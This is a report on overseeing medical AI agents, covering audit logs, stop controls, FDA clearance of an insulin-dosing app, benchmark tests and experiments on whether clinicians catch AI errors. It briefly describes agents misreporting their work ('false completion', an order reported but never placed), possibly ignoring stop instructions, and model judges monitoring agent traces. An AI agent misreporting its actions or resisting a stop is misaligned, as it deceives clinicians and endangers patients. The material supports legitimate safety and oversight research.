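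The hospital also needs a log of each search, the server's reply, the proposed dose, the result of every check and the name of the person who signed. The software that carries out the agent's requests should write the log, because the agent's account may be wrong. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) describes an error called false completion, in which an agent reports an order that it never placed. If the agent wrote the log, it could record Adler's new prescription as sent when it wasn't, and she would go on taking the old dose.

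Past logs are a poor guide to how an agent will behave if the vendor has since replaced the model. Pinning a version means the hospital keeps using one named version until it has tested the next. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes with their model vendors, and has proposed rerunning the same performance test every night to detect unannounced changes. The instructions, tool list and dose table also need version numbers. A typing error that changed 40 to 400 in the dose table would raise the dose limit tenfold, even if the model stayed the same.

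Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the agent. A message telling the model to stop is only another instruction that it might not follow, so the stop control should cancel the agent's access to the record. Under SMART on FHIR, a program with offline access can renew its permission after the user has logged off, so Adler's doctor wouldn't stop the agent by logging off. Stopping the agent also doesn't recall a prescription that has already reached the pharmacy. Staff would have to find that order in the log and cancel it.

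### UpDoc and its fixed dosing rules

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Between appointments, it uses a plan set by the patient's clinician to work out the repeated small changes in insulin dose that many people with diabetes need. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281).

Accounts differ on what the FDA cleared. In June 2026 the manufacturer, UpDoc (2026), announced clearance of the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", but in September a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that used generative AI, which produces text or images.

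The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classes UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The manufacturer's summary, which the FDA published with its clearance letter, describes a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" that collects data by voice or chat, and a separate "Clinical Service". Neither that summary nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the public record identifies no model, version or prompts, and says the June announcement might concern a newer clearance. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, takes the announcement to refer to the December clearance.

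The FDA cleared a dose calculator that patients can talk to. Only the company says that the conversational part is a language model, and the public documents don't show that the agency assessed one. A possible explanation consistent with both is that the FDA doesn't count a device as using generative AI when the model doesn't influence the dose.

The documents are much clearer about the dosing. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, or lets a connected meter send the readings. The software then calculates the next dose using only the clinician's rule. Each dose change is autonomous, but it follows a rule that a clinician has approved.

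By default, a single change can't exceed 20% in either direction, so a patient on 30 units could go to anything between 24 and 36. The clinician can set a different limit and decides how often the dose may rise, from every 3 to every 10 days. Three successive increases of 20% would take 30 units to about 52, so preventing a large rise within weeks depends on the maximum dose. The dose can fall daily, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. The summary mentions no such trigger for repeated increases.

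The plan also limits how the software responds to symptoms. If the patient reports a symptom that her plan covers, the software may change the dose, or lock and tell her to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the software always locks. This is sensible because it leaves unexpected symptoms for a person to interpret. The system also keeps dated logs of readings, doses taken, meals, symptoms, instructions and the clinician's changes to the plan. An investigator could use these to tell whether a bad dose came from the clinician's rule or from a wrong reading.

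The main remaining danger is that the software records what a patient says incorrectly. Innolitics infers from the documents and the company's patents that the conversational part turns speech into structured facts and passes them to the dosing rules. If a patient says her blood sugar is 70 and the software records 170, the rules will work as designed but calculate an increase for a patient who may need less insulin. The 20% limit reduces the harm from one such mistake. A connected meter would avoid it, but no meter can report symptoms. If a patient mentions feeling shaky and the conversational part doesn't record it as a symptom, the software won't lock. The public documents give no error rate for turning speech into facts.

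The FDA approved a plan under which UpDoc can make certain changes to its software without applying for a new clearance. These include raising the highest insulin dose a clinician can set, changing how the system defines symptoms such as those of low blood sugar, and adding new ways to enter data. Every change must pass all of its tests and keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan keeps conversation and dosing separate but lets the company adjust some of the limits.

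Documents like these show what the software can do, provided that the manufacturer built it as described, but not whether patients have better blood sugar or fewer dangerous lows. The manufacturer tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but according to the summary, "no clinical testing was performed". Evidence about patients has to come from other sources, such as a Stanford trial of an earlier voice-based insulin system.

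How much authority a device has doesn't depend on whether it uses a language model. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (September 2026) announced an app that recommends insulin doses directly to patients. The company says clinicians don't have to approve each change or configure the initial settings. The announcement doesn't mention a language model, yet clinicians have less control over the app than over UpDoc. Steptoe expects each successor to UpDoc to give the model a little more of the decision. UpDoc announced in September that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system.

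### What engineers can prove and what they have to test

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every input in a stated range, whereas testing checks only the inputs someone tries.

For an image classifier, the property might be that slightly brightening or darkening any of the pixels never changes the result. The verifier replaces each pixel's value with a range and works out the lowest and highest score that the classifier could give. Take a toy classifier with two pixels, *x* and *y*, that calculates a score of 2*x* − *y* and flags the scan if the score is above 0.5. If *x* lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.2, then:

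- lowest score = 2(0.6) − 0.2 = 1.0
- highest score = 2(0.7) − 0.1 = 1.3

The classifier will flag every scan in that range, even though nobody has tested them all. A real network repeats this kind of calculation over many layers, and the estimated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so proofs usually cover only small changes around a particular image. They show that a result is stable but not that it is correct, so a classifier that misses a tumour may miss it throughout the range.

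The method depends on a fixed calculation and a range of inputs that engineers can state in numbers. Adler's agent has neither. It searches her record, and each result affects its next search, so its input could include anything a doctor, laboratory or other hospital has ever written about her. Engineers can't define a range of harmless changes to a clinical note as they can for a pixel, because deleting a single "not" reverses the meaning. An outside database may also return different results tomorrow.

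Engineers can still verify some of the software around the agent. The program that checks Adler's prescription compares a few numbers with fixed limits. Engineers could prove that it never passes a dose above 40 mg, whatever the agent proposes, but they couldn't prove that 20 mg is the right dose for her.

Testers can check the agent itself by writing down the steps that a clinical protocol requires, running the agent on many cases and comparing its actions with those steps. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's discussion paper considers a similar approach for generative AI in general, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. The paper acknowledges that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. According to Innolitics, the tests would apply to the finished product as configured for use, since the underlying model alone has none of the product's limits.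 They would check whether an agent detects when a tool has failed, stays within its scope when a user tries to manipulate it, and stops for a person before an irreversible action. An agent would also fail if it refused too often.

Tests of this kind can miss errors if they check only the result. Ghafouri studied this with MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks written by physicians that agents carry out on a simulated record system. Ghafouri planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct runs, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose error or a missing laboratory check. In 38 copies, the agent placed an order without the laboratory check that should have come first. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 because it examined only the orders, and an order for 20 mg of lisinopril looks the same whether or not the agent has checked the patient's potassium.

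Ghafouri also had six language models judge the runs. When they saw only the final answer, they couldn't pick out errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record system's replies, they caught far more of the errors, and false alarms fell to 7%. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Combining the judges with a rule-based checker that could consult the full record worked best, catching 97% of the planted errors and missing about a dozen.

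This is good evidence for checking the steps as well as the outcome, but the 97% figure probably overstates how well the method works. The checker's rules cover mostly the same kinds of mistakes that Ghafouri planted, and real agents will make others. The simulated system also acknowledged orders without saving them, so Ghafouri couldn't trace an error beyond the order itself.

### Override conditions and records of reasoning

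Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, propose a module that reviews the ethics of an agent's decisions and keeps an auditable record of the agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning. They also want hospitals to define override conditions, such as a high-risk treatment or an irreversible outcome, that require a person to step in. The system would record who stepped in, so that someone could later answer for the decision.

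Bisson and colleagues use an invented example to show why limits on drugs and doses aren't enough. A patient with advanced pancreatic cancer wants aggressive treatment whatever the odds, but the agent recommends palliative care because another round of chemotherapy would bring little benefit and serious side effects. The recommendation conflicts with her wishes, but a dose checker wouldn't flag it because it breaks no rule about drugs. An override condition for such decisions would at least bring in someone who could talk to her. Bisson and colleagues report no test of either proposal.

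Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, apply similar ideas to warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Their agent would follow the patient's clotting results, alert staff immediately to critical values and schedule a review of borderline ones, but a person would have to approve any change of dose. They present this as an illustration, not a validated system. Rahmim and colleagues describe a prototype called PILOT, which shows a confidence level for each tumour outline it proposes on a CT scan. This could help a physician decide which outlines to check, but outlining a tumour is a much narrower task than deciding when to hand over a patient's treatment.

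In Ghafouri's experiment, showing the judges the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and the record system's replies did not improve their overall performance. It lowered their detection of misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points, perhaps because a fluent explanation made a wrong number more convincing. The judges were language models, and human auditors might respond differently. Still, an auditor who wants to know whether the agent checked Adler's potassium would do better to look in the log for the search and the server's reply before reading the agent's explanation.

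## Tests on stored cases, simulated records and patient-actors

Researchers can test a medical agent before using it on patients by giving it cases whose answers they already know. Some use stored cases, such as old scans with a confirmed diagnosis. Others build a simulated health record, in which the agent can order drugs without affecting anyone, or hire actors to play patients from a script. Doctors can work through the same cases, so researchers can compare them directly with the agent, which is hard to do in a busy hospital.

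Many published scores are for models that have since been replaced, so they are poor evidence of what current software can't do. But a test that can't detect a certain kind of mistake won't detect it in a newer model either.

### Reading images

Imaging agents usually rely on specialised programs to analyse the images. In MedRAX, an agent for chest X-rays, a language model plans the work and calls programs that classify diseases, outline organs or locate a finding. Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues introduced it in *MedRAX* (2025) and tested it on 2,500 questions about 675 stored cases. It answered 63% correctly, while OpenAI's general model GPT-4o answered 56% correctly without these programs.

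Xu and colleagues describe similar agents for other kinds of image. CT-Agent uses separate components for different parts of the body, and CPathAgent views a whole pathology slide at low magnification and then chooses where to zoom in. Xu and colleagues list conflicts between tools as a major open problem for X-ray agents. If one program reports fluid around Ruth Adler's lung and another doesn't, the language model has to choose between the two results, even though it called the programs because it couldn't read the image reliably itself.

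General models can also read images directly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested the public chat versions of five models on 50 difficult cases. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The test's developers later reported 51% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, only about three cases more than the trainees.

In late 2025, specialists had a wide but quickly shrinking lead on hard cases. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so a hospital would have to rerun the test with the model it plans to use to find out how much of the lead remains. Even then, a set of difficult diagnoses wouldn't show how often the model finds disease in healthy people, which matters most for an agent that clears normal scans.

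### Acting in a simulated record

MedAgentBench, the set of 300 tasks that Ghafouri used to study planted errors, separates finding information from changing the record. In a retrieval task, the agent might look up a patient's latest potassium result. In an action task, it might check that result and, if it is low, order replacement potassium at the right dose. Jiang, Black and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *MedAgentBench* (2025), where the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the retrieval tasks but only 54% of the action tasks.

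Both figures are out of date, and current models probably do better. Action tasks are likely to remain harder, because the agent has to find the right information, make a decision and then write a correct order. The 54% may also be too high, because the benchmark's grader does not detect the skipped laboratory checks that Ghafouri planted.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called MIRA in a simulated emergency department with patient records in the FHIR format. MIRA interviews the patient, requests a physical examination, orders blood tests and scans, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and arranges admission. A second language model plays the patient, using only the history in a real patient's notes. The 574 cases come from a Boston hospital's records from 2008 to 2019 and cover eight conditions,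 including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer.

MIRA reached the hospital's diagnosis in 89% of the cases. Two groups of doctors worked through 311 of them in the same simulation. MIRA was right in 88% of these, a group of four board-certified physicians in 78%, and a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians in 71%.

MIRA's treatment decisions are harder to score. It requested 54% of the procedures in the patients' records, and the board-certified physicians requested 38%. Two good doctors may treat the same patient differently, so some of the omissions are probably harmless. Others could be serious, such as a missed operation, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two.

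A physician also checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions, for 56 patients. The numerical dose was wrong in 11 prescriptions, and the route, such as by mouth or into a vein, was wrong in 15. MIRA's software restricts many fields to lists of valid values, so MIRA can't order a blood test that doesn't exist. But it can still choose a valid route that is wrong for the drug.

In a separate experiment, a modified version of MIRA decided which of 80 patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung to admit. It admitted all 38 who needed a hospital bed and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. These errors were cautious, but they would fill beds unnecessarily if a hospital let the agent admit patients by itself.

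*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models for dangerous advice, using 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Experts rated more than 4,000 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. The worst model gave severely harmful recommendations in 22% of cases. The best models were safer than generalist physicians. About 77% of the errors were omissions, in which a model failed to recommend something the patient needed.

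Prior review can miss omissions. When Adler's doctor opens a staged order for 20 mg of lisinopril, she can check the dose, but the screen doesn't show that the agent should also have ordered a blood test for two weeks later. A dose checker would probably not catch this either. To catch it, reviewers would have to consider what else each case needs, which takes longer than checking the agent's orders.

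### Working through a diagnosis

MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, starts with a few lines about a patient and must request any further information. It uses a language model to play a panel of doctors, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis while another monitors the cost. Nori, Daswani and colleagues tested it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a price for every test it ordered. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, compared with an average of 20% for generalist physicians, and spent about 20% less on tests than they did. Ferber and colleagues suggest adding a similar cost monitor to MIRA.

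An oncology agent that Ferber and another team described in 2025 relied more on outside tools. In it, GPT-4 could use programs that predict mutations from tumour slides and measure tumours on scans, and could search medical guidelines. In 20 realistic cancer cases, 91% of the agent's clinical conclusions were correct. The tools raised accuracy from 30% for GPT-4 alone to 87%. Twenty cases are too few to estimate how often the agent would fail in practice, but the large gain suggests that the tools supplied information the model badly needed.

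Other additions help only while the underlying model is weak. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) extended AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations, to care over several visits. One part of the system talks to the patient, and another compares the case with medical guidelines. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, the researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary-care physicians on 100 cases, with actors as patients. Raters judged AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 72%.

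That version of AMIE ran on an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the researchers put the same design on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, its advantage over the model alone almost disappeared. The Decoder points out that newer models wouldn't make the parts of MIRA that connect it to hospital systems obsolete in this way. Even a better model would still need a way to retrieve Adler's potassium level.

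### AMIE under a physician's review

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested guardrailed AMIE, a version of the system with much less authority. It may take a patient's history but may not give her individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to her, such as a test, drug or lifestyle change. A physician has to approve any such advice before the patient receives it, but can do so hours after the conversation, so nobody has to watch it live.

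Suppose Adler contacts a clinic about her cough, and the clinic uses this system. AMIE asks about her symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family. It forms a list of possible diagnoses without telling her, and asks further questions to narrow the list. It then summarises her answers, lets her correct the summary and explains that a physician will see the conversation. If she asks whether she has cancer, it should decline to answer. A separate language model checks each reply before she sees it and revises any that contains advice, with up to three attempts per reply.

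After the conversation, AMIE writes a note with Adler's account, any measurements she reported, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to her. The physician sees the transcript, note and message on one screen, can edit the note and message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

In this design, the rule that a physician must release the message is a stronger limit than the ban on advice during the conversation. The system enforces the release rule by keeping the diagnosis and plan in the physician's queue until she acts, while the ban depends on language models recognising advice.

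#### The comparison

Actors played 60 patients by text chat. Each scenario ran three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary-care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision). The 20 physicians were early in their careers, with a median of 4.5 years in practice, and they were joined by 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like AMIE, they all had to take a history, give no advice, and write a note and a draft message.

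Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the notes and drafts without knowing who had written them. The researchers told these reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the patient. A further 19 physicians then rated the conversations, the notes and the reviewers' changes.

| | AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
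| Conversations without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| False or misremembered details in notes | 12.5% | 21% | 14% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

Software graded the diagnoses against the scenarios' answers, and the physicians who rated the diagnoses also preferred AMIE's. Its plans were less impressive, containing 38.5% of the next steps that the scenario writers had listed, only slightly more than the 33% and 34% in the other groups' plans. As in the NOHARM study, the weakness seems to be omitted recommendations, although a good plan need not include every listed step.

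None of AMIE's conversations definitely contained individual advice, compared with 15% of the physicians' and 5% of the other clinicians'. But only one rater judged each conversation, and it can be hard to tell what counts as advice. When three raters labelled earlier AMIE conversations for advice, they agreed 80% of the time. In one borderline case, a patient gave AMIE a blood pressure reading, and AMIE replied that a more detailed log would be helpful, "but for now, that's fine". This may have meant that the log could wait, but a patient could easily think it meant her blood pressure was fine.

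#### What the review cost and added

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. The saving is modest, and the comparison is between two separate studies. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. The seven reviewers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding.

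The review rarely improved the diagnoses. Physician raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13 and did not change its quality in 43. The same reviewers improved the physicians' lists in 12 scenarios and the other clinicians' lists in 10. Raters also thought the reviewers failed to edit AMIE's message to the patient appropriately in 43% of cases.

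Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. AMIE's lists were better to begin with, so there was more room to make them worse. The reviewers had no training in this kind of work. They may also have imagined a different clinic than the raters did, since the scenarios didn't specify which tests or services were available. And many edits made changes that the ratings barely captured, such as removing a false detail or sending the patient for more urgent care.

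The last explanation matters most for deciding whether to keep the review. The reviewers seem to have slightly raised the error rate for diagnoses, and their work took considerable time. But a slightly worse list of diagnoses may do no harm, while a missing instruction to go to hospital could kill someone. In one case, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The pain was in the transcript, where a careful reviewer could find it. Catching a few omissions like this could outweigh 13 slightly worse lists, but the study didn't measure harm in a way that would settle the matter.

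The reviewers were also limited to sending a message or requesting a follow-up consultation, but several wanted to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. A physician who answers for the outcome needs to be able to do these things, because otherwise she may see that a patient is in danger and have no quick way to act.

### Objections and replies

#### Selected cases

The way researchers select cases can make a task easier. MIRA's developers kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched their main diagnosis at discharge, to exclude illnesses that appeared later in the stay or that nobody could have diagnosed on the first day. But this also removed patients whom the emergency doctors misdiagnosed at first, the patients who would benefit most from a second opinion.

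Two physicians then reviewed 600 of the remaining cases and removed 26 more. Ferber and colleagues reply that these 26 lacked essential information, such as a chest image for pneumonia, and that the reviewers didn't remove cases for being difficult. This answers the objection to the second step but not to the first. In the main experiment, every patient also had one of eight serious conditions and was admitted to hospital. An agent in a real emergency department would also see people with indigestion or a pulled muscle, and the 89% doesn't measure how often the agent would send them for surgery.

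The MAI-DxO cases are also unusual because they were published in a journal, which chooses cases that are instructive and that often baffled the doctors who first saw them. MAI-DxO's score is good evidence that it can diagnose puzzling cases, but a clinic mostly needs an agent that recognises common illnesses and doesn't order expensive tests for minor ones.

#### Doctors without their usual tools

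The physicians in the MAI-DxO study couldn't use search engines, reference works or colleagues, because a search could have turned up the published answer. But generalists who are baffled by a patient normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. Their 20% score therefore measures unaided memory and reasoning, and probably understates what they would achieve at work.

MIRA's simulation offered 246 separate blood tests, but not the panels that let a doctor order a dozen at once. The developers left out panels to make the task harder for the software. MIRA requested 51% of the blood tests in the records, and the board-certified group of physicians requested 28%. If the physicians also had to pick tests one by one, that could partly explain the difference, because choosing 40 tests from a long list takes a person time and patience but is effortless for a program.

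Ferber and colleagues stress that MIRA and the physicians worked under identical conditions, but identical conditions can still favour one side. The guardrailed AMIE study has the same weakness, because physicians had to type and withhold their diagnosis, whereas they learn to develop and discuss one as they question a patient. Vedadi and colleagues accept this. They call their design an "AI-centric workflow" and warn against treating the results as a measure of how well the clinicians work in practice. They say the control groups only help to put AMIE's scores in context. That is reasonable, but it means the study is not proof that AMIE takes a better history than a doctor.

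#### Questions seen in training

A model can score well on a case because its training data included the answer. MIRA's cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database that thousands of researchers have used. Access requires registration, so Ferber and colleagues think it unlikely that the models learned from it. But they can't rule it out and suggest treating MIRA's scores as a possible upper limit, because the companies that trained the models don't disclose their data.

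The MAI-DxO team addressed the problem by setting aside the 56 most recent cases, many of which appeared after the models' training ended. The system did about as well on these as on the others. For guardrailed AMIE, a laboratory that prepares clinical examinations wrote new scenarios, so the model can't have seen them. The scenarios did reuse conditions from an earlier AMIE study, and the developers had tuned part of the system on conversations from that study. New scenarios are the best protection of the three, but they become less useful each time they are published.

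#### Rare and severe errors

An average score can look good while a few patients come to serious harm. A physician checked MIRA's treatment of 56 patients for six kinds of danger and found no severe drug interactions, allergy mismatches or unsafe opioid prescriptions. This is encouraging, but if such errors affected 5% of patients, a sample of 56 would still contain none about 6% of the time. MIRA also admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed, but that result is compatible with missing up to about 1 in 13. Showing that an error rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 cases without an error.

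Small samples can also hide differences between groups of patients. MIRA's developers changed one feature of the patient at a time, for example making the patient anxious or able to speak only French, and ran 80 cases for each change. Changing the patient's sex lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points. The effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six changes, and Ferber and colleagues conclude that MIRA's performance was stable. The data don't support such a strong conclusion, because the plausible drop ranges from 2.5 to 17.5 points. The result is a reason to run a larger test.

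Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of patients would have received care that departed from best practice, and they call for active monitoring and safeguards for each patient.

### What a good score can justify

Tests like these can settle whether an agent is competent at a defined task. For example, MIRA's lists of the medicines patients were already taking included 95% of the drugs in the hospital's own lists, and 99.6% of MIRA's entries were correct. Listing medicines is a narrow task with a clear answer that a clinician can check. Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to begin with similar jobs, such as assembling sets of blood tests and drafting requests to other departments, with a physician reviewing the agent's work.

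A bad score is also useful, because an agent that often prescribes the wrong dose in a simulated record should not prescribe alone in a real one. A good score is weaker evidence, because stored patients don't react to what the agent does. If MIRA prescribes the wrong drug, the simulated patient's blood pressure doesn't fall and her next blood test is the one from the old record, so MIRA never has to notice that its treatment is failing and change it. Actors following a script also won't misread or ignore the final message, as the real patients who later talked to AMIE could.

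Simulations also leave out much of what happens in a clinic. Zhu and colleagues point to information that arrives late and in pieces, limits on time and money, and differences between sites and scanners, none of which affects a fixed accuracy score. Baydili and colleagues note that high accuracy on past cases doesn't establish that a diagnostic tool is useful. Competency tests of the kind the FDA is considering would have the same limits if they used only stored or simulated cases.

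The tests also can't show that a physician's approval makes an agent safe. The reviewers of guardrailed AMIE knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting. The researchers also didn't plant dangerous mistakes in the drafts to measure how many the reviewers would catch. A clinic that relied on prior review would need that measurement, taken with physicians as busy and as used to the software as its own.

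## Experiments on whether clinicians catch an AI system's errors

Prior review protects a patient from an AI system's mistake only if the reviewer notices it. The study of guardrailed AMIE did not plant mistakes for its reviewers, but other researchers have inserted wrong answers into the output of a real or pretend AI system and counted how often clinicians accepted them.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

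Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. For each one, the screen showed a suggested category on BI-RADS, the scale that grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from AI software, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the software. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

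| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with others that had wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 misleading cases without any suggestion. If those 12 were harder to read, that might explain part of the gap, but probably not 60 percentage points.

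Inexperienced readers were much more likely than experts to follow an AI suggestion that was too high, which might lead to an unnecessary biopsy. When the suggestion was too low, experts were just as likely as other readers to follow it, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). That mistake is more dangerous because it may leave a cancer untreated.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity similarly fell from 71% to 39% when the software failed to flag cancers. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. If an agent cleared Ruth Adler's scan, her radiologist might therefore not look closely enough at the nodule to disagree.

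False alarms seem easier for experts to resist. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal whether or not they had AI.

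*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect in pathology, where experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, experts changed a wrong verdict to a right one 29 times and a right verdict to a wrong one 38 times. Those 38 errors are about 7% of all the assessments, but this rate isn't comparable with the mammography results because it includes cases where the advice was correct. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to push the estimates further from the truth.

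### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received recommendations without errors. The researchers planted errors in the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

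The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, it was about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice could be larger. The training didn't prevent automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so the physicians with flawed advice may still have done better than they would have without AI.

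The experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a review of an agent's work. The researchers built CORA, an agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. It checks whether it has found enough, searches again if not, and then gives an answer with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then read CORA's answer, rated whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

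Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, physicians switched to a wrong answer 17 times. They did so in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one cited source supported CORA's answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

Citations can therefore help a reviewer reject an unsupported answer, but they can also make other mistakes more convincing. The researchers didn't randomise how supportive the sources looked, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. A plausible wrong answer might persuade a physician and also make its sources seem relevant.

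### Draft reports and an agent's steps

Reviewers do better when their only job is to find errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted errors such as omissions, insertions and left-right confusion in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, other specialists and trainees 80.0%, and GPT-4 82.7%. By contrast, a radiologist signing drafts at the end of a shift expects most of them to be correct.

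GPT-4's result suggests that software could do some of this checking, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that language models are much worse at noticing missing facts than wrong ones. The researchers removed facts from notes of medical consultations and asked language models to score the incomplete and complete versions. Across eight designs, the models gave the incomplete note the lower score only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. For notes with added or altered facts, the figure was 79% to 94%. An open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues think this weakness is characteristic of software judges, not of review in general.

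The models did better when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive version of this method flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A hospital could give its clinicians the same kind of list, but Fox and colleagues tested the method only on models, not on clinicians.

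An agent can also make a mistake that never appears in its final output, such as skipping Adler's potassium check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and calls for supervising agents while they run. Ghafouri's results support the first claim, because the judges caught far more of the planted errors once they could see the agent's actions and the record system's replies.

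Those judges were language models, though, and a busy clinician might skim a long log or ignore it. The physicians in the CORA experiment saw an answer and its sources but not the searches that produced them, so their results provide little evidence about how well a clinician would check 20 steps.

### Why a clinician with AI can do worse than AI alone

Chanda and colleagues published counts from which readers can calculate how often reviewers accepted the AI system's wrong answers and how often they rejected its right ones.

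| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

Physicians working alone were wrong in 29% of decisions. After seeing CORA's answers, they were wrong in 128 of 736 (17.4%), while CORA itself was wrong in 92 (12.5%). The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's mistakes but got 67 questions wrong that it had answered correctly. In 61 of those 67 cases, they had started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt CORA's.

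Earlier trials found a similar pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to work with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 did better than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

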